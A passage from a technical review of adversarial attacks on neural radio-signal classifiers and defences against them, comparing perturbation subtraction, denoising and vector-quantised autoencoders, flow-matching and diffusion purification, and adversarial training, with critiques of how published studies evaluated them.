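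Subtraction here made the classifier perform worse than it did without a defence. If the receiver subtracts a vector $\boldsymbol{\delta}'$ that is unrelated to the real perturbation $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ and equally strong, the remainder $\boldsymbol{\delta} - \boldsymbol{\delta}'$ has about twice the energy of the original perturbation. The copy has also learned to produce vectors that fool the classifier, so the receiver adds a second attack to the first. A subtraction defence should therefore check that its estimate matches the received signals and subtract nothing if it does not.

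A single fixed perturbation vector worked as well against an undefended modulation classifier as varying ones did. A defender who tests only the undefended classifier would see no reason to worry about varying perturbations.

Varying the perturbation doesn't help the attacker if the perturbations are too similar. Bahramali and colleagues studied this on a link whose transmitter and receiver are neural networks trained together. In the first version of the attack, averaging over 10,000 pilots still removed much of the damage, because the generator's perturbations had a large common part. After the researchers required the perturbations to differ more, averaging no longer helped. A defender with an exact copy of the first generator, including its parameters, could cancel the attack, but the researchers think a defender is unlikely to obtain one.

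They also retrained the receiver on perturbed signals. This worked well against a fixed vector, though not as well as subtraction, but it worked poorly against changing vectors. On the neural link, with the perturbation 6 dB weaker than the signal, the changing attack raised the rate of wrongly decoded blocks ten-thousandfold despite the retraining. Against a receiver for OFDM, the multi-carrier scheme used in Wi-Fi and mobile networks, it raised the bit-error rate ninefold. The fixed vector had little effect in either case.

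These results date from 2021, and later work suggests that changing perturbations can be countered. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Wireless Signal Classifiers using CDI-aware GANs* (2023) reports that a generator built with channel information can also serve as a defence, making a classifier notably more robust to such attacks.

### Perturbations that resemble noise

Bahramali and colleagues tested whether a receiver that cannot remove a changing perturbation could at least recognise it. They trained a small neural network to tell perturbations from Gaussian noise and scored it by F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of perturbations caught. Guessing gives an F1 of 0.5 in this test. The network scored 0.99 against the ordinary generator. When the researchers also trained the generator to imitate Gaussian noise, the score dropped to about 0.6 and the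 attack weakened only slightly. A stricter imitation requirement lowered the score to 0.53 but weakened the attack considerably, although it remained harmful.

The experiment used the neural link, where each perturbation has only 14 numbers. A modulation classifier's window has 256, which gives a detector far more data in which to find a pattern. The detector had a single hidden layer of 50 units, and a larger detector might have done better. But its task was easier than a real receiver's because it was given the perturbation alone, not mixed with an unknown signal.

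## Reconstructing the clean signal with a learned model

A reconstruction model is a neural network that has learned from examples what clean signals look like. It replaces each received window with a similar one that looks clean, and the classifier labels the replacement. This method does not require part of the perturbation to lie outside the signal's band, as filtering does, or the perturbation to repeat, as subtraction does.

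### The nearest plausible signal

The 256 numbers in a 128-sample window are highly redundant. At eight samples per symbol, the window covers 16 symbols. Each symbol is one point in the complex plane, so about 32 numbers and a few channel effects determine the whole window. Clean signals therefore lie on a low-dimensional manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space of all possible windows. A perturbation usually pushes the signal off this surface, and the model is meant to return it to the nearest point on it.

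If the surface were flat and had 32 dimensions, this projection would reduce a random perturbation's power to an eighth on average, or by 9 dB. Real windows also contain receiver noise, which has components in every direction and blurs the surface. "Clean" in this section means only that nobody has attacked the signal.

An attacker can do better than a random perturbation by moving the signal along the surface, towards another class. The 256 points of 256QAM form groups of four, and the centre of each group lies almost exactly on a point of 64QAM with the same average power. An attacker synchronised with the symbols can therefore turn 64QAM into genuine 256QAM by adding a weak four-point signal. Without noise, this takes about 1.2% of the signal's power. The nearest plausible signal is then a 256QAM signal, and no model could detect from the window alone that the transmitter sent something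 else.

### Denoising autoencoders

An autoencoder consists of an encoder, which compresses the window into a shorter list of numbers, and a decoder, which expands the list back into a full window. A denoising autoencoder is trained to reconstruct the undamaged original from a damaged signal.

In *Robust Eavesdropping in the Presence of Adversarial Communications for RF Fingerprinting*, Yuan and Sahay (2025) used a learned model to protect a receiver that decides whether a WiFi device is trusted. In their scenario, the device perturbs its own signal so that an eavesdropper can't identify it. The intended receiver is designed to remove any perturbations before classifying the signal.

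The receiver takes 256 I/Q samples from the preamble, the fixed sequence that opens a WiFi transmission. The autoencoder reduces these 512 numbers to 64 and expands them again. If $s_i$ is a clean received signal, $\tilde{s}_i$ the autoencoder's input, $E$ the encoder and $D$ the decoder, training minimises the mean squared error

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{512}\,\bigl\|s_i - D(E(\tilde{s}_i))\bigr\|_2^2.$$

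Half of the training pairs match a perturbed signal with its clean version. The other half use the same clean signal as input and target, so the network learns to leave unperturbed signals unchanged. Yuan and Sahay set the power of the training perturbations to 20 dB below the signal, which gave the best balance across the range they tested.

The data came from 30 devices, five of them trusted. The researchers trained on recordings from four days and tested on recordings from a fifth day. Without perturbations, the receiver's accuracy was about 88%. FGSM perturbations cut the accuracy of an unprepared eavesdropper to as little as 30%, and PGD cut it to 20%. The receiver's accuracy stayed high over the whole range of perturbation powers. An eavesdropper with a masked autoencoder, which learns to fill in randomly deleted samples, levelled off at 67% under FGSM with an L2 limit.

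In these classifier-only attacks, the transmitter computed its gradients on the receiver's classifier without the autoencoder. The transmitter also wanted the receiver to succeed, and the autoencoder had trained on the same kinds of perturbation. The result shows that two cooperating parties can hide a fingerprint from a third, but it is much weaker evidence that the autoencoder would stop a hostile transmitter.

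An earlier defence used an autoencoder to pre-train the classifier rather than to reconstruct signals during operation. In *Mitigation of Adversarial Examples in RF Deep Classifiers Utilizing AutoEncoder Pre-training*, Kokalj-Filipovic, Miller and colleagues (2019) trained an autoencoder to reproduce signals of four modulations from RML2018.01A, then discarded the decoder and used the encoder's weights in a classifier. FGSM with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ lowered the accuracy of a conventionally trained classifier by 30% or more on average, and that of the pre-trained one by considerably less. The attack used the pre-trained classifier's own gradient, so it accounted for the defence, but it took only one step.

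Pre-training also made the attack harder to detect from the classifier's outputs. The researchers used the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to compare the classifier's output probabilities for 50 clean and 50 attacked signals. For the conventional classifier, the p-values were practically zero. For the pre-trained one, they rose to 0.02 for BPSK, 0.16 for QPSK and 0.5 for 8PSK, so the test no longer detected the attack on QPSK and 8PSK. A defence that brings the classifier's outputs for attacked signals closer to those for clean signals can weaken a detector that relies on those outputs.

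### Keeping a device's fingerprint

A denoiser could remove a device's fingerprint along with the perturbation, since both are small distortions. Yuan and Sahay's training target largely prevents this because it is the signal as it arrived from a particular device, including the distortions from its hardware, rather than the ideal preamble in the WiFi standard. Removing the fingerprint therefore increases the loss. Every device also sends the same preamble, so the 64 numbers in the middle of the autoencoder don't have to represent any data and can instead represent what differs between devices and channels.

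This loss measures the energy of an error, regardless of its importance. Suppose, for illustration, that a fingerprint is 30 dB weaker than the signal and a perturbation is 20 dB weaker. If the network can't separate the two, keeping both produces ten times the error of erasing both, so training favours erasing the fingerprint. Because the autoencoder returns plausible signals, it might also move the fingerprint of a device it has never seen towards that of a trusted one. An operator should therefore measure how often the system accepts unknown devices after reconstruction, as well as its overall accuracy.

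A partial remedy is to train for the features that matter as well as for the waveform. In *Design and Verification of Robust Modulation Recognition Framework Under Blind Adversarial Attacks*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did this for modulation classification by training an autoencoder in three stages, first for accurate reconstruction, then for sparse features, and finally for agreement in meaning between the purified signal and the clean original. Its middle layer uses an adaptive threshold to find abnormal features, then keeps only the strongest features. The autoencoder runs in front of an existing classifier, which needs no retraining.

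On 12 simulated digital modulations with fading, accuracy was a little over 80% under targeted white-box attacks and nearly 90% under black-box attacks. Removing the autoencoder lowered accuracy under strong attacks by only 4.02 percentage points for a convolutional network and 2.36 points for a transformer, so most of the accuracy did not depend on the autoencoder, and the attacks may have been rather weak. It is unclear whether the white-box attacks were computed against the classifier alone.

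### Replacing the signal with codewords

An ordinary autoencoder passes on a weakened copy of many perturbations, because a small change in its middle layer causes a small change in its output. Vector quantisation can remove a small change completely by replacing the encoder's output with entries from a fixed list, much as a digital receiver rounds a noisy sample to the nearest symbol.

Garuso and Kokalj-Filipovic applied this in a vector-quantised variational autoencoder (VQVAE), which processes a window of 1,024 samples as follows:

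1. The encoder, a stack of convolutional layers, turns the window into 64 slices of 512 numbers each.
2. A learned codebook contains 128 vectors of the same length, called codewords. For each slice $z_j$, the model selects codeword $e_k$ with a probability proportional to $\exp(-\|z_j - e_k\|^2)$, so close codewords are by far the most likely.
3. The decoder builds a new window from the 64 selected codewords.

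The researchers trained all three parts together for 200 epochs, or passes through the training data, with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} + \beta\left(\mathcal{L}_{c} + \mathcal{L}_{Q} + \mathrm{KL}\right), \qquad \beta = 0.01.$$

The reconstruction loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}$ is the mean squared error between the original window and its reconstruction. The commitment loss $\mathcal{L}_{c}$ pulls the encoder's output towards the selected codewords, and the quantisation loss $\mathcal{L}_{Q}$ pulls the codewords towards the encoder's output. The Kullback–Leibler term discourages the model from relying on only a few codewords by penalising selection probabilities that differ from a uniform distribution.

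Garuso and Kokalj-Filipovic derive this loss from the information bottleneck, a principle for deciding what a compressed representation $Z$ of a signal $X$ should keep. Its objective is to maximise

$$I(Z;Y) - \beta\, I(Z;X),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another, and $Y$ is the quantity of interest. For a classifier, $Y$ is the label. For the VQVAE it is the signal itself, so nothing in the objective says that a perturbation is unimportant. The perturbation disappears only because the codebook, trained on clean signals, has no good way to represent it.

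Selecting one of 128 codewords takes 7 bits, so the 64 selections for a window take 448 bits, compared with 65,536 bits for the original window at ordinary computer precision. Most of the signals carry more than 448 bits of data. The dataset has two samples per symbol for every scheme but one, so a 16PSK window contains 512 symbols of 4 bits each, or 2,048 random bits, which the compressed version can't preserve. The decoder can at best produce a window with the general characteristics of 16PSK, and a receiver could not recover the message from it. The researchers suggest that Open RAN components could exchange the compressed version to save bandwidth. That would suit a component that only identifies the modulation, but not one that has to decode the data.

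### How well the codebook protects

The researchers tested two ways to use a codebook on six types of high-SNR waveform. One puts the VQVAE in front of an ordinary classifier. The other builds the codebook into the classifier, which has no decoder and labels the signal directly from the codewords. They compared both with a continuous variational autoencoder (VAE), which compresses the signal without rounding.

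| System | Attack computed on | FGSM, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | PGD, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected classifier | The classifier | not stated | about 33% |
| VAE before the classifier | The classifier only | 84% | 54% |
| VQVAE before the classifier | The classifier only | over 95%* | over 95%* |
| Classifier with built-in codebook | The whole system | over 90% | about 90% |

*Stated for "small to medium" perturbations.

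The comparison between VAE and VQVAE is fair because both faced classifier-only attacks, and rounding made a large difference under PGD. The results don't support Garuso and Kokalj-Filipovic's conclusion that the VQVAE protects slightly better than the built-in codebook, because the attack on the VQVAE system didn't account for the codebook, whereas the attack on the other system used a network that contained it. The built-in codebook's 90% is therefore the more impressive result. But random selection from a list gives an attacker only approximate gradients, so a better attack might lower it.

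The built-in codebook reduced accuracy on clean signals only slightly, from 100% for the unprotected classifier to 99.47%. The researchers chose the codebook size that worked best for the VQVAE, so a different size might suit the built-in version better.

The perturbations were strong. *A look at adversarial attacks on radio waveforms from discrete latent space* (Garuso, Kokalj-Filipovic and Kaasaragadda, 2025), an earlier study of the same six waveforms, gives the standard deviation of the signal values as 0.25. An FGSM perturbation with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ therefore has $(0.1/0.25)^2$, or 16%, of the signal's power, a PSR of −8 dB. At $\varepsilon = 0.2$, which the 2026 study describes as barely perceptible, it has 64%, and an operator who monitors signal quality would very likely notice it.

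Rounding fails abruptly when the perturbation is strong enough to change many of the selected codewords. In the 2025 study, which also used classifier-only attacks, the VQVAE recovered the shape of the signals fairly well at $\varepsilon = 0.2$. At $\varepsilon = 0.3$, where the perturbation is stronger than the signal, reconstruction under PGD failed for every waveform except 2FSK. The researchers attribute this exception to 2FSK's constant amplitude, which most of the other waveforms lack.

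The selected codewords may also reveal an attack. Garuso and colleagues found that clean 2FSK signals use only part of the codebook. An FGSM variant that changes a signal's amplitude and leaves its phase intact altered relatively few of the 64 selections for 2FSK, but many of the replacements were codewords that clean 2FSK signals never use. A receiver could count such codewords and raise an alarm, although an attacker who knows this could try to avoid them.

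### Denoising with flow matching

Liu and colleagues reconstruct signals with a method from image generation. A diffusion model creates an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. In most such models, the network predicts the noise or a mixture of noise and data. *Back to Basics* (Li and He, 2025) argues that it should predict the clean data instead. Clean images lie near a low-dimensional manifold but noise does not, so even a network with limited capacity can predict clean images in a very high-dimensional space. Liu and colleagues adapt the paper's model, JiT ("Just image Transformers"), to radio, assuming that I/Q signals also lie near a low-dimensional manifold.

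Training uses only unattacked signals. For each window $x$, the algorithm draws Gaussian noise $n$ and a random time $t$ between 0 and 1, and mixes the two:

$$x_t = t\,x + (1-t)\,n.$$

At $t = 0$ the mixture is pure noise, and at $t = 1$ it is the original window. As $t$ increases, the mixture moves in a straight line from one to the other with velocity

$$v = x - n = \frac{x - x_t}{1-t}.$$

The network receives $x_t$ and $t$ and returns an estimate $\hat{x}$ of the original window. Putting $\hat{x}$ in place of $x$ gives the estimated velocity $\hat{v}$. Training minimises the squared difference between the two velocities, a technique called flow matching. The terms in $x_t$ cancel, which leaves

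$$\|\hat{v} - v\|^2 = \frac{\|\hat{x} - x\|^2}{(1-t)^2}.$$

The loss is thus an ordinary reconstruction error with a weight that depends on $t$. The weight is 11 at $t = 0.70$ and 100 at $t = 0.90$, so errors on lightly damaged signals count most. This suits the defence, because an attacked signal still resembles the clean one. The weight would grow without limit as $t$ approaches 1, so the original image code keeps the denominator $1-t$ at or above 0.05, as *Just Image Transformers with Late-Stage Pixel Refinement* (2026) describes.

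The network is a six-layer transformer that works on 64 patches of 16 samples, with each patch represented by 256 numbers. A final linear layer produces the new window.

To clean a received signal, the defender passes it to the network with a fixed start time, such as 0.85, and classifies the output. There is no gradual removal of noise over many steps. The network's output already is the estimated clean signal, and a single step from $x_t$ to $t = 1$ at the estimated velocity leads exactly there:

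$$x_t + (1-t)\,\hat{v} = \hat{x}.$$

The start time determines how much of its input the network treats as noise. If signal and noise have the same scale, the mixture at time $t$ has a noise-to-signal power ratio of $(1-t)^2/t^2$, which is −7 dB at $t = 0.70$, −15 dB at 0.85 and −19 dB at 0.90. The network therefore changes the signal more when the start time is lower.

Unlike the noise in the training mixtures, the perturbation in an attacked signal is not Gaussian. The signal also arrives at full strength, whereas the mixtures contain the original window multiplied by $t$. At a start time of 0.70, the signal is therefore 43% larger than in the training mixtures. The published procedure does not correct for this difference in scale, which may cause some of the damage at low start times. Multiplying the input by $t$ first would be a simple way to test this.

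### Removing the perturbation without damaging the signal

Liu and colleagues tested their denoiser on the 24 modulations of RML2018.01A at an SNR of 10 dB. The classifier was a residual network, a convolutional network with shortcuts between layers. All the attacks were classifier-only. One of them, MIM, is a version of BIM that accumulates gradients from earlier steps, which helps its perturbations work against other networks. The next table gives accuracy for five of the nine start times they tried.

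| Start time | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean signals | 37.69% | 43.62% | 53.50% | 70.00% | 80.39% |
| PGD, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | 38.97% | 42.93% | 44.97% | 42.30% | 37.89% |
| PGD, $\varepsilon = 0.2$ | 36.70% | 39.80% | 38.63% | 37.10% | 34.07% |
| MIM, $\varepsilon = 0.2$ | 28.83% | 26.90% | 25.77% | 22.83% | 19.17% |
| AutoAttack, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | 32.33% | 36.27% | 41.00% | 46.73% | 49.30% |
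| C&W, 9 iterations | 36.33% | 40.25% | 46.67% | 61.25% | 70.67% |

At a start time of 0.70, the classifier is about equally accurate on clean signals and on signals attacked by PGD with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, but it labels fewer than 40% of either correctly because the denoiser has removed much of what distinguishes the modulations. At 0.90, clean accuracy more than doubles, but the denoiser leaves more of the perturbation in place. Accuracy under this attack is highest at a start time of 0.80. When $\varepsilon$ is doubled, the peak moves to 0.75, since a stronger perturbation needs more denoising.

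The best start time therefore depends on how often attacks occur. Moving it from 0.80 to 0.90 raises clean accuracy by 26.9 percentage points and lowers accuracy under PGD at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ by 7.1 points. The lower setting gives better overall accuracy only if an attacker perturbs more than 79% of the signals. The monitoring station would see few attacks, so 0.90 is the better setting for it. An even higher value might be better still, because clean accuracy was still rising at 0.90. For a military receiver under constant attack, a lower value might be better.

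Very light denoising can defeat C&W and DeepFool attacks, because their minimal perturbations leave the signal just across a class boundary, where even a slight change can return it to the correct side. Defeating these attacks is therefore little evidence that a denoiser can stop an adversary who is willing to use more power.

The AutoAttack results suggest a weakness in the test. AutoAttack combines four attacks, so it should normally reduce accuracy at least as much as PGD with the same limit. But at a start time of 0.85, accuracy was higher under AutoAttack (46.73%) than under PGD (42.30%). The likely reason is that AutoAttack optimised its perturbations against the classifier alone, and an attack's strength against the classifier doesn't determine how much of the perturbation remains after denoising.

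Training the classifier on denoised signals might recover some of the lost clean accuracy. Liu and colleagues used the existing network, which had learned from ordinary noisy windows, whereas the denoiser's output probably contains less noise and has a slightly different shape. In the low-pass filter experiments, most of the gain seemed to come from training the classifier on filtered signals.

### What the relative improvements amount to

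Liu and colleagues compare their denoiser, with the start time fixed at 0.85, to adversarial training on PGD-perturbed signals. They report most results as relative improvements. If the denoiser has accuracy $a$ and a relative improvement of $r$, the accuracy of adversarial training is $a/(1+r)$. On clean signals, the denoiser's accuracy is 70.00% and the improvement is 10.20%, so adversarial training reached $70.00/1.102$, or about 63.5%, which is 6.5 percentage points lower.

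For most attacks, only the smallest improvement factor across several attack strengths is reported. Dividing the reconstruction method's accuracy by this factor gives the highest accuracy that adversarial training could have had.

| Signals | Denoiser | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 70.0% | 63.5% |
| PGD, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | 42.3% | at most 35.1% |
| PGD, $\varepsilon = 0.2$ | 37.1% | at most 30.8% |
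| MIM, $\varepsilon = 0.2$ | 22.8% | at most 21.9% |
| AutoAttack, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | 46.7% | at most 32.7% |
| DeepFool, 5 steps | 60.1% | 30.2% |
| C&W, 9 iterations | 61.3% | 32.1% |

The denoiser's lead over the other defence is largest against DeepFool and C&W, where it is about twice as accurate. Under PGD, the lead is at least 6 or 7 percentage points, but the classifier still mislabels most attacked signals with either defence.

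The comparison may also favour the denoiser, because the attack on the denoising system was computed without the denoiser. If the researchers attacked the adversarially trained classifier with its own gradients, as is usual, that attack took the whole defence into account. Computing the attack on the denoising system through both the denoiser and the classifier would make the comparison fair.

The denoiser took 1.21 hours to train on one RTX 3090 graphics card. Adversarial training took 14.68 hours on the same card, mainly because PGD has to compute new perturbations throughout. An operator can also try different start times for the denoiser without retraining anything.

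### Adding noise before removing it

Liu and colleagues pass the attacked signal directly to the denoiser. DiffPure, the first defence for image classifiers to use a pre-trained diffusion model, adds random noise to the input before removing the noise and perturbation together. The added noise dilutes the perturbation and makes the input more like the noisy examples the model was trained on, but it also hides details of the original. The model can then return a convincing image of the wrong class, which *NADD* (2026), a study of this method for images, calls a purification error. *NADD* identifies the trade-off between diluting the perturbation and preserving the original details as the limit on how strong an attack such defences can withstand.

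Image experiments show the same trade-off as the radio results. In *Defending Against Frequency-Based Attacks with Diffusion Models* (2025), adding more noise improved accuracy under attack but reduced accuracy on clean images. The defence lowered clean accuracy by 8.62% on average.

A defender can vary the amount of noise from input to input. *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (2026) sets the level for each sample using the diffusion model's own estimate of how far the sample is from typical data. For radio, a defender could use a start time near 1 for signals that look clean and a lower one for suspicious signals. As with other suspicion scores, an attacker could try to manipulate the estimate.

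The generative defence of Zhang and colleagues, which weights two classifier branches by how suspicious a signal looks, adds noise after reconstruction. It uses a generative adversarial network, in which a generator produces signals and a discriminator tries to tell them from real ones. The generator $G$ receives an attacked signal and learns to produce the clean original while also fooling the discriminator. The defence then computes what the generator removed, $\Delta x = x - G(x)$, and replaces it with random noise $\Delta n$ of the same power:

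$$x_r = G(x) + \Delta n.$$

If the signal was attacked, $\Delta x$ contains much of the perturbation, and replacing it with noise destroys the perturbation's structure. The replacement does little harm to a clean signal, because $\Delta x$ is then mostly noise already. The amount of added noise thus adapts to each signal, and the classifier still receives a window with a noise level like those it was trained on.

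The tests used ten modulations at an SNR of 10 dB. The attacker knew neither the classifier nor the defence and computed perturbations on three substitute networks, so these attacks were weaker than classifier-only attacks with full knowledge of the classifier. The strongest attack, an iterative method with momentum and adaptive step sizes, lowered accuracy by about 65 percentage points at a PNR of −6.5 dB. With the defence, accuracy was 10.78% higher than with adversarial training and 15.02% higher than with training on noisy signals.

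Clean accuracy was 99.63%, compared with 81.61% for adversarial training. The design of the experiment explains much of this result. The test included only signals that the undefended classifier had labelled correctly, so that classifier would score 100% on them. The branch for clean signals also receives the original window, not the reconstruction. The 99.63% therefore shows that the detector sends clean signals to the right branch, but gives little evidence of how much damage the generator does.

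A diffusion model can also guide a search for a better signal instead of producing one directly. Suppose a denoiser $D$ has learned to remove Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$. Its correction to an input then points towards more probable signals, because for an ideal denoiser

$$\nabla_x \log p_\sigma(x) = \frac{D(x) - x}{\sigma^2},$$

where $p_\sigma$ is the probability density of noisy signals. A receiver can take repeated small steps in this direction and so move an attacked signal towards the clean ones.

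*Robust Wireless Receivers Against Over-The-Air Attacks via Diffusion-driven Adaptation* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses denoising gradients in this general way to protect neural receivers, which recover the transmitted data instead of naming the modulation. The method adjusts each received signal to increase its likelihood under a pre-trained diffusion model, then combines several decisions of the same receiver for reliability. It needs no information about the attack, and across a range of attacks it reduced the bit-error rate by a factor of about ten compared with other defences. The term "over-the-air" describes only how the perturbation reaches the receiver, so it leaves open whether the attacks targeted the receiver alone or the diffusion model as well.

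Recovering data is a stricter test of reconstruction than classifying modulation is. If the model replaces one QPSK signal with a different one, a modulation classifier still gives the right answer, but a data receiver would output the wrong bits.

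## Training the classifier to be less sensitive

Filters and reconstruction models change the signal before it reaches the classifier. A defender can instead train the classifier so that a perturbation of limited power no longer changes its prediction. This usually adds no time to classification. It also makes the defence easier to test, because an attack that uses the trained network's gradient automatically targets the whole defence.

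### Why ordinary training leaves a network sensitive

Before its last layer turns them into probabilities, a network computes one score per class. Let the margin $m(x)$ be the score of the true class minus the highest score of any other class. A small perturbation $r$ changes the margin by about $r^{\mathsf T}\nabla_x m$, so a perturbation of length $\varepsilon$ can lower it by at most about $\varepsilon\|\nabla_x m\|_2$. The length of this gradient is the network's sensitivity at $x$, the largest change in output per unit of change in the input. The label can change once $\varepsilon$ reaches roughly

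$$\varepsilon_{\min} \approx \frac{m(x)}{\|\nabla_x m(x)\|_2}.$$

Multiplying every score by ten makes the network more confident but no more robust, because the margin and the gradient both grow tenfold. To improve robustness, training has to raise the ratio of the margin to the size of the gradient.

Ordinary training does little to reduce a classifier's sensitivity to adversarial perturbations. The loss depends on the network's outputs for the training windows, and hardly on how quickly those outputs change when the input changes slightly. Receiver noise in the windows penalises sensitivity only weakly, because little of the noise lies along the gradient. A network can therefore classify noisy signals accurately and still be far too sensitive to a computed perturbation of the same power.

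Another cause is the kind of features that networks learn. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026), a general machine-learning study, reviews research showing that some features predict the label well on clean data but change under small perturbations. In radio, the high-frequency components that a low-pass filter removes are probably an example. A network that stops using such features becomes more robust but less accurate on clean signals.

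### The adversarial training procedure

Adversarial training puts the attack into the training objective. Over $N$ training windows, it looks for the parameters that solve

$$\min_\theta \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\max_{\|r_i\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x_i + r_i, y_i).$$

The inner maximisation finds the worst permitted perturbation for each window, and the outer minimisation adjusts the network to classify the perturbed windows correctly. With $\varepsilon = 0$ this is ordinary training. In practice, each training step works like this:

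1. Take a batch of labelled windows.
2. Compute a perturbation for each window with the network's current parameters, using FGSM or PGD.
3. Compute the loss on the perturbed windows with their true labels.
4. Update the parameters to reduce that loss.

The classifier's parameters change at every update, so old perturbations become less effective and the algorithm has to compute new ones throughout training. Each PGD step requires a forward and a backward pass through the network, as does each parameter update. Training with ten-step PGD therefore takes about eleven times as much computation as ordinary training.

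The number and size of the PGD steps matter because an attack that stops early leaves the network untrained against the worst perturbations. Maroto, Bovet and Frossard (2021), in *SafeAMC*, trained with seven steps of 0.36 times the perturbation limit, and Liu and colleagues with ten steps of a quarter of the limit. Both sets of steps add up to about two and a half times the limit, enough to cross the whole permitted range.

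Many researchers also keep some clean signals in the training data and minimise a mixed loss,

$$\gamma\, L(\theta, x, y) + (1-\gamma)\, L(\theta, x + r, y).$$

A larger $\gamma$ favours clean accuracy. A related method called TRADES computes the ordinary loss on clean signals only and adds a penalty if the perturbation changes the output. *SORA* (2026), a study of faster adversarial training, gives its objective as

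$$L(\theta, x, y) + \frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{\|r\|\le\varepsilon} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x+r)\right),$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of class probabilities. The penalty doesn't use the true label, so it acts directly on sensitivity. In its image experiments, *SORA* sets $1/\lambda$ to 6.

Training a radio classifier also requires deciding how to set $\varepsilon$ when the SNR varies. In their transformer study, Zhang and colleagues used larger training perturbations at higher SNRs. A fixed PNR would make them larger at lower SNRs instead, because noise makes up more of the received energy in a weak signal. The strongest perturbations would then be applied to the signals that are hardest to recognise, where the network can learn least from them.

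### SafeAMC

Maroto and colleagues tested adversarial training on a version of VT-CNN2 and a more modern residual network, using the 24 modulations of RML2018.01A. The attacker knew all the weights of the trained network and used 20 steps of PGD. The next table gives accuracy for perturbations at three power levels relative to the signal.

| Network and training | No attack | PSR −25 dB | PSR −20 dB | PSR −15 dB |
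|---|---|---|---|---|
| VT-CNN2, ordinary | 45.2% | 9.9% | 5.1% | 2.0% |
| VT-CNN2, trained at −20 dB | 37.2% | 29.2% | 25.1% | 13.7% |
| VT-CNN2, trained at −15 dB | 32.4% | 30.4% | 27.8% | 21.4% |
| Residual network, ordinary | 60.8% | 24.6% | 17.7% | 10.6% |
| Residual network, trained at −20 dB | 36.1% | 34.2% | 32.5% | 28.6% |
| Residual network, trained at −15 dB | 31.2% | 30.5% | 30.0% | 28.1% |

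The dataset includes signals with SNRs as low as −20 dB, which partly explains the low clean accuracy. The perturbations were weaker than in many other tests. At an SNR of 10 dB, a PSR of −20 dB corresponds to a PNR of −10 dB.

Adversarial training made both networks much less sensitive to perturbations. The residual network trained at −20 dB lost only 3.6 percentage points of accuracy under an attack of that strength, whereas the ordinary one lost 43. But compared with the ordinary network, its accuracy was 24.7 points lower on clean signals and only 14.8 points higher under attack, so it makes fewer errors overall only if the attacker perturbs more than about 63% of the signals. For VT-CNN2, which lost 8 points on clean signals and gained 20 under attack, the threshold is 29%. A monitoring station that is rarely attacked would be better off with the ordinary version of either network, unless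 errors under attack are much more harmful than others.

Stronger training perturbations made VT-CNN2 more robust, but the residual network trained at −15 dB did worse on every test than the one trained at −20 dB, even under the −15 dB attack. Maroto and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, which affects complex networks more, and recommend tuning the training perturbation like any other setting.

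They also repeated the tests with Gaussian noise added after the perturbation, 20 dB below the signal, to imitate a channel between the attacker and the receiver. At a PSR of −20 dB, the noise raised the ordinary residual network's accuracy from 17.7% to 25.1%, but the adversarially trained network's only from 32.5% to 32.8%. Tests that inject the perturbation directly into the input can therefore overstate how much adversarial training would help against an attack transmitted over a real channel.

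### Estimating the strength of the attack first

A network trained at one perturbation strength may do badly at others. Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler trained VT-CNN2 on equal amounts of clean data and FGSM data with $\varepsilon = 0.005$, then tested it on RML2016.10a at an SNR of 16 dB. It was more accurate than the ordinary network when the attacker used an $\varepsilon$ of 0.005, 0.0025 or 0.001. They attribute this to the perturbations pointing in the same direction and differing only in length. Against much weaker perturbations, the adversarially trained network could be less accurate than the ordinary one.

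In their remedy, published in 2024, a recurrent network first estimates $\varepsilon$ from the received signal, choosing among 0, 0.001, 0.003 and 0.005. The system then passes the signal to a classifier trained for that strength. The estimator was right 72% of the time and within one level 97% of the time. It mistook 31% of clean signals for attacked ones, which would be a very high false-alarm rate for a detector. The error does less harm here because the signal still gets a label from a classifier trained for a similar strength.

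At $\varepsilon = 0.005$, VT-CNN2 had an accuracy of about 10%, and the two-step system reached about 60% at high SNR. This is the source of the published gain of "up to 50%", and it depends on several conditions:

- The attack was FGSM, the same method as in training, at exactly the strengths used in training.
- The perturbation was very strong. The researchers found that $\varepsilon$ must stay below 0.002 to keep it at least 10 dB weaker than the signal. At 0.005 it has about six times as much power, which puts it only about 2 dB below the signal.
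- The researchers computed the training perturbations on the original network, and the attacker appears to have used that network too. An attack on the retrained classifiers and the estimator together would be harder to withstand.

The system also lost some accuracy on clean signals, mainly between −10 and 10 dB. Against DeepFool, training on FGSM perturbations improved accuracy by only 8% at SNRs above 0 dB. Training on DeepFool perturbations instead raised accuracy to 57% at high SNR, so the defender needs to guess the type of attack as well as its strength.

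### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies usually include adversarial training as a baseline for a newer defence, so researchers have little reason to tune it carefully. Even so, their results consistently show its drawbacks. Adversarial training was less accurate on clean signals than both Liu and colleagues' denoiser and the generative defence with two classifier branches, and it took about twelve times as long to train as the denoiser.

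Robustness gained by training on one attack still transfers poorly to others. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned their classifier on PGD perturbations with $\varepsilon = 0.16$, and its accuracy fell to just over 30% under DeepFool and C&W. They conclude that the network's robustness is largely specific to the kind of perturbation used in training. Part of the drop may have occurred because DeepFool and C&W, which have no fixed power limit, used perturbations larger than the training limit for some signals.

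Adversarial training also fails against familiar attacks if they are strong enough. In Zhang and colleagues' transformer study, PGD at a PNR of 0 dB defeated both adversarially trained comparison systems. Relative to the signal, that perturbation had ten times as much power as the one in SafeAMC's tests at −20 dB.

### The ceiling set by noise and similar modulations

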